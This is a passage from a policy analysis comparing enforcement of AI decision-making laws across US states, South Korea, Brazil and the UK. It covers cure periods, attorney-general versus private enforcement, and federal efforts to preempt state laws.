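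This approach lets regulators act without waiting for a new law to start. In 2024, the data-protection regulator published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and some guessed gender and ethnicity from names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. But the companies had taken part voluntarily, so the worst suppliers may have stayed away.

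People in Britain affected by AI systems can use equality law. Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, from its platform in 2021 after face-recognition checks failed to verify him. He sued for race discrimination with help from his union and the national equality body, and the company settled in 2024. British data-protection law also lets people contest significant automated decisions and obtain human intervention, although a 2025 Act made it easier for companies to justify such decisions.

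Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to flag possible fraud in claims for benefit advances. Its own analysis found that the system selected people unequally by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024 because campaigners had used freedom-of-information law. The department said that its staff make the final decisions.

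### One enforcer or a right to sue

Colorado and Texas leave enforcement of their AI laws to the attorney general, for good reasons. An attorney general can collect complaints from many people and demand documents before going to court, whereas an applicant usually sees only her own rejection email. A single enforcer also gives companies a consistent interpretation of a new law and has no need to bring a weak case just to get a settlement.

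The drawback is that the law goes unenforced if that one office is busy or unwilling. For 2026–27, Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for the new law, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time position. If an investigation takes one person three months, that pays for fewer than two a year. The department can assign other staff only by taking them off other cases.

Laws on face recognition and other biometric data in Illinois and Texas allow a rough comparison of private and state enforcement, because Illinois lets individuals sue and Texas does not. Facebook users in Illinois sued over the company's photo-tagging feature in 2015 and won a $650 million settlement, from which about 1.6 million people received nearly $400 each. Texas sued the company in 2022, in the first case under a law more than a decade old, and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. That money went to the state rather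 than to the people whose faces the company had analysed.

The Illinois law also shows why businesses fear private lawsuits. It set damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and in 2023 the state's highest court decided that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff used their fingerprints to log in at work, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. In 2024, lawmakers limited damages to one award per person.

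That limit seems better than abolishing private claims. If people could sue for a fixed sum, say $1,000, when a deployer ignores a request for correction or review, companies would have a reason to respond without facing ruinous liability. Illinois has since extended its employment discrimination law expressly to AI, from 2026, and job applicants there can file a complaint and eventually sue.

Most enforcement results so far come from older laws. In 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and test its models for unfair results after Massachusetts's attorney general alleged that its automated lending disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety tests, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. The Texas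 AI Act appears to have led to no public penalties, and the duties in Colorado and California have not yet begun.

### Cure periods

Colorado and Texas both give a company 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies it. In Texas, the attorney general cannot sue if the company corrects the violation in time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies where necessary. Otherwise, the company faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

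Cure periods can bring results faster than lawsuits, which take years. California's privacy law used to give companies 30 days to correct a violation, and in 2021 the state's attorney general reported that 75% of notified companies had done so in time. A small office can also send many letters for the cost of one trial, and some companies honestly misunderstand new rules. Crenshaw (2026) makes this case on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Colorado's final rules will arrive shortly before the law takes effect, and the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that does not bind him later. The Chamber wants a year's delay or, failing that, a written policy that isolated errors do not count as "knowing" or "repeated" violations.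 EPIC, a privacy group, objected instead that the draft rules already let deployers avoid responsibility.

A cure may not repair the harm to people already affected. Suppose a Colorado employer uses a ranking tool to help reject 5,000 applicants a year and never tells them. After 18 months the attorney general sends a notice, and on the fiftieth day the employer starts informing new applicants. It pays nothing, although the maximum penalty of $20,000 for each of the 7,500 earlier applicants would have come to $150 million. Those applicants still do not know that they could have asked for a review.

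A guaranteed cure period also gives companies less reason to comply before they receive a notice of violation. Colorado limits this problem by letting the attorney general skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Texas makes no such exception, which is odd because its law mainly prohibits intentional acts. A company that deliberately used AI to discriminate might escape a penalty in Texas by stopping within 60 days, unless the attorney general could show that the violation was impossible to cure.

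Lawmakers could easily require companies to do more to cure a violation. The Texas privacy law requires a company that corrects a violation to inform the affected consumer if it has her contact details (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154*). The Texas AI Act has no such requirement. Colorado's law does not define a cure, so its attorney general could refuse to consider a violation cured until the employer has written to all 7,500 applicants and offered them a review. That would keep the procedure fast and give some help to applicants already rejected.

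Colorado's cure period and the attorney general's duty to report on it are both repealed on 1 January 2030. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many companies received a cure period and how many failed to use it. Lawmakers will therefore have only two reports to help them judge the policy.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to override one. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 Act, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit. According to the National Law Review, this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

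Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement while the legislature was working on changes. The law firm Proskauer notes that he did not intend to write rules for the 2024 Act. The resulting *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes the new law. The attorney general cannot open an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request.

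Suppose the attorney general adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI files on 12 January and the court decides on 12 April. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general can act only on violations after 26 April 2027. Employers will owe applicants notices and reviews from 1 January, but for almost four months they could provide neither without being punished. The order binds only the attorney general, so applicants can still bring discrimination claims. A private right to sue over missing notices and reviews would also have survived, had the law included one.

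Supporters of federal override have a practical point about conflicting rules. A company that uses one hiring tool in Colorado and California has to apply two different tests of human involvement and send different notices. xAI also argues that Colorado's 2024 Act would have violated free speech by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The Justice Department argues that making companies prevent unintended differences between groups violates equal protection, according to *federal court halts colorado ai law enforcement days before june deadline*, an anonymous case summary. Presumably, the department worries that companies would treat individuals differently by race to even out the results.

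Opponents reply that a company can often reduce such differences by dropping a poor criterion, such as a career break, without considering anyone's race or sex. They also point out that Congress has not passed national protections for people whom AI systems reject. The equal-protection argument no longer applies to much of Colorado's law, since the new version dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, though companies could still challenge the required notices as compelled speech. A federal proposal of July 2026 nevertheless singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

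States have had more success when they resisted. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI, again with the Justice Department's support, asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge refused in September 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the main reasons were xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether other state laws would survive. xAI has appealed.

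In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state requirement that employers explain rejections would probably survive, because it concerns the use of AI. Colorado's requirement that providers document their training data might not, and employers need some of that information for their explanations. In return, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. That may be worthwhile, but it would not replace the protections that rejected applicants lost. A national standard for notices, corrections and reviews would resolve conflicts between state rules without removing applicants' remedies.

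### The regimes compared

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who must monitor after release | Who learns of harm | Who enforces | Chance to cure first | What an affected person can demand or sue for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused by court order | Nobody; providers and deployers keep records | The person, after an unfavourable decision | Attorney general only | 60 days until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations | Explanation, correction and human review within limits; can sue only under other laws |
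| Texas: in force since January 2026 | Nobody in general | Nobody, unless someone complains | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions | 60 days | Can complain; can sue only under other laws |
| California: automated-decision rules start 1 January 2027 | Businesses review risk assessments periodically and after material changes | No general duty to report harm; the person can ask about a decision | Privacy agency and attorney general | No guaranteed period | Explanation, and an opt-out or appeal with exceptions; can sue for discrimination |
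| South Korea: in force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Companies offering high-impact AI manage its risks | No general duty to report harm from high-impact AI | Ministry of Science and ICT | In practice often yes, through correction orders and the grace period | Explanation where feasible; further rights under privacy law; damages only under other laws |
| Brazil: bill passed by the Senate, apparently not yet law | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | The authority, for serious incidents | Data-protection authority together with sector regulators | No general right | Explanation, challenge and human review; can sue alone or as a group, with help on proof |
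| United Kingdom: no general AI law | Depends on the sector, for example device manufacturers | The sector's regulator, where a duty exists | Existing regulators | No general right | Human intervention in significant automated decisions; can sue under equality and data-protection law |
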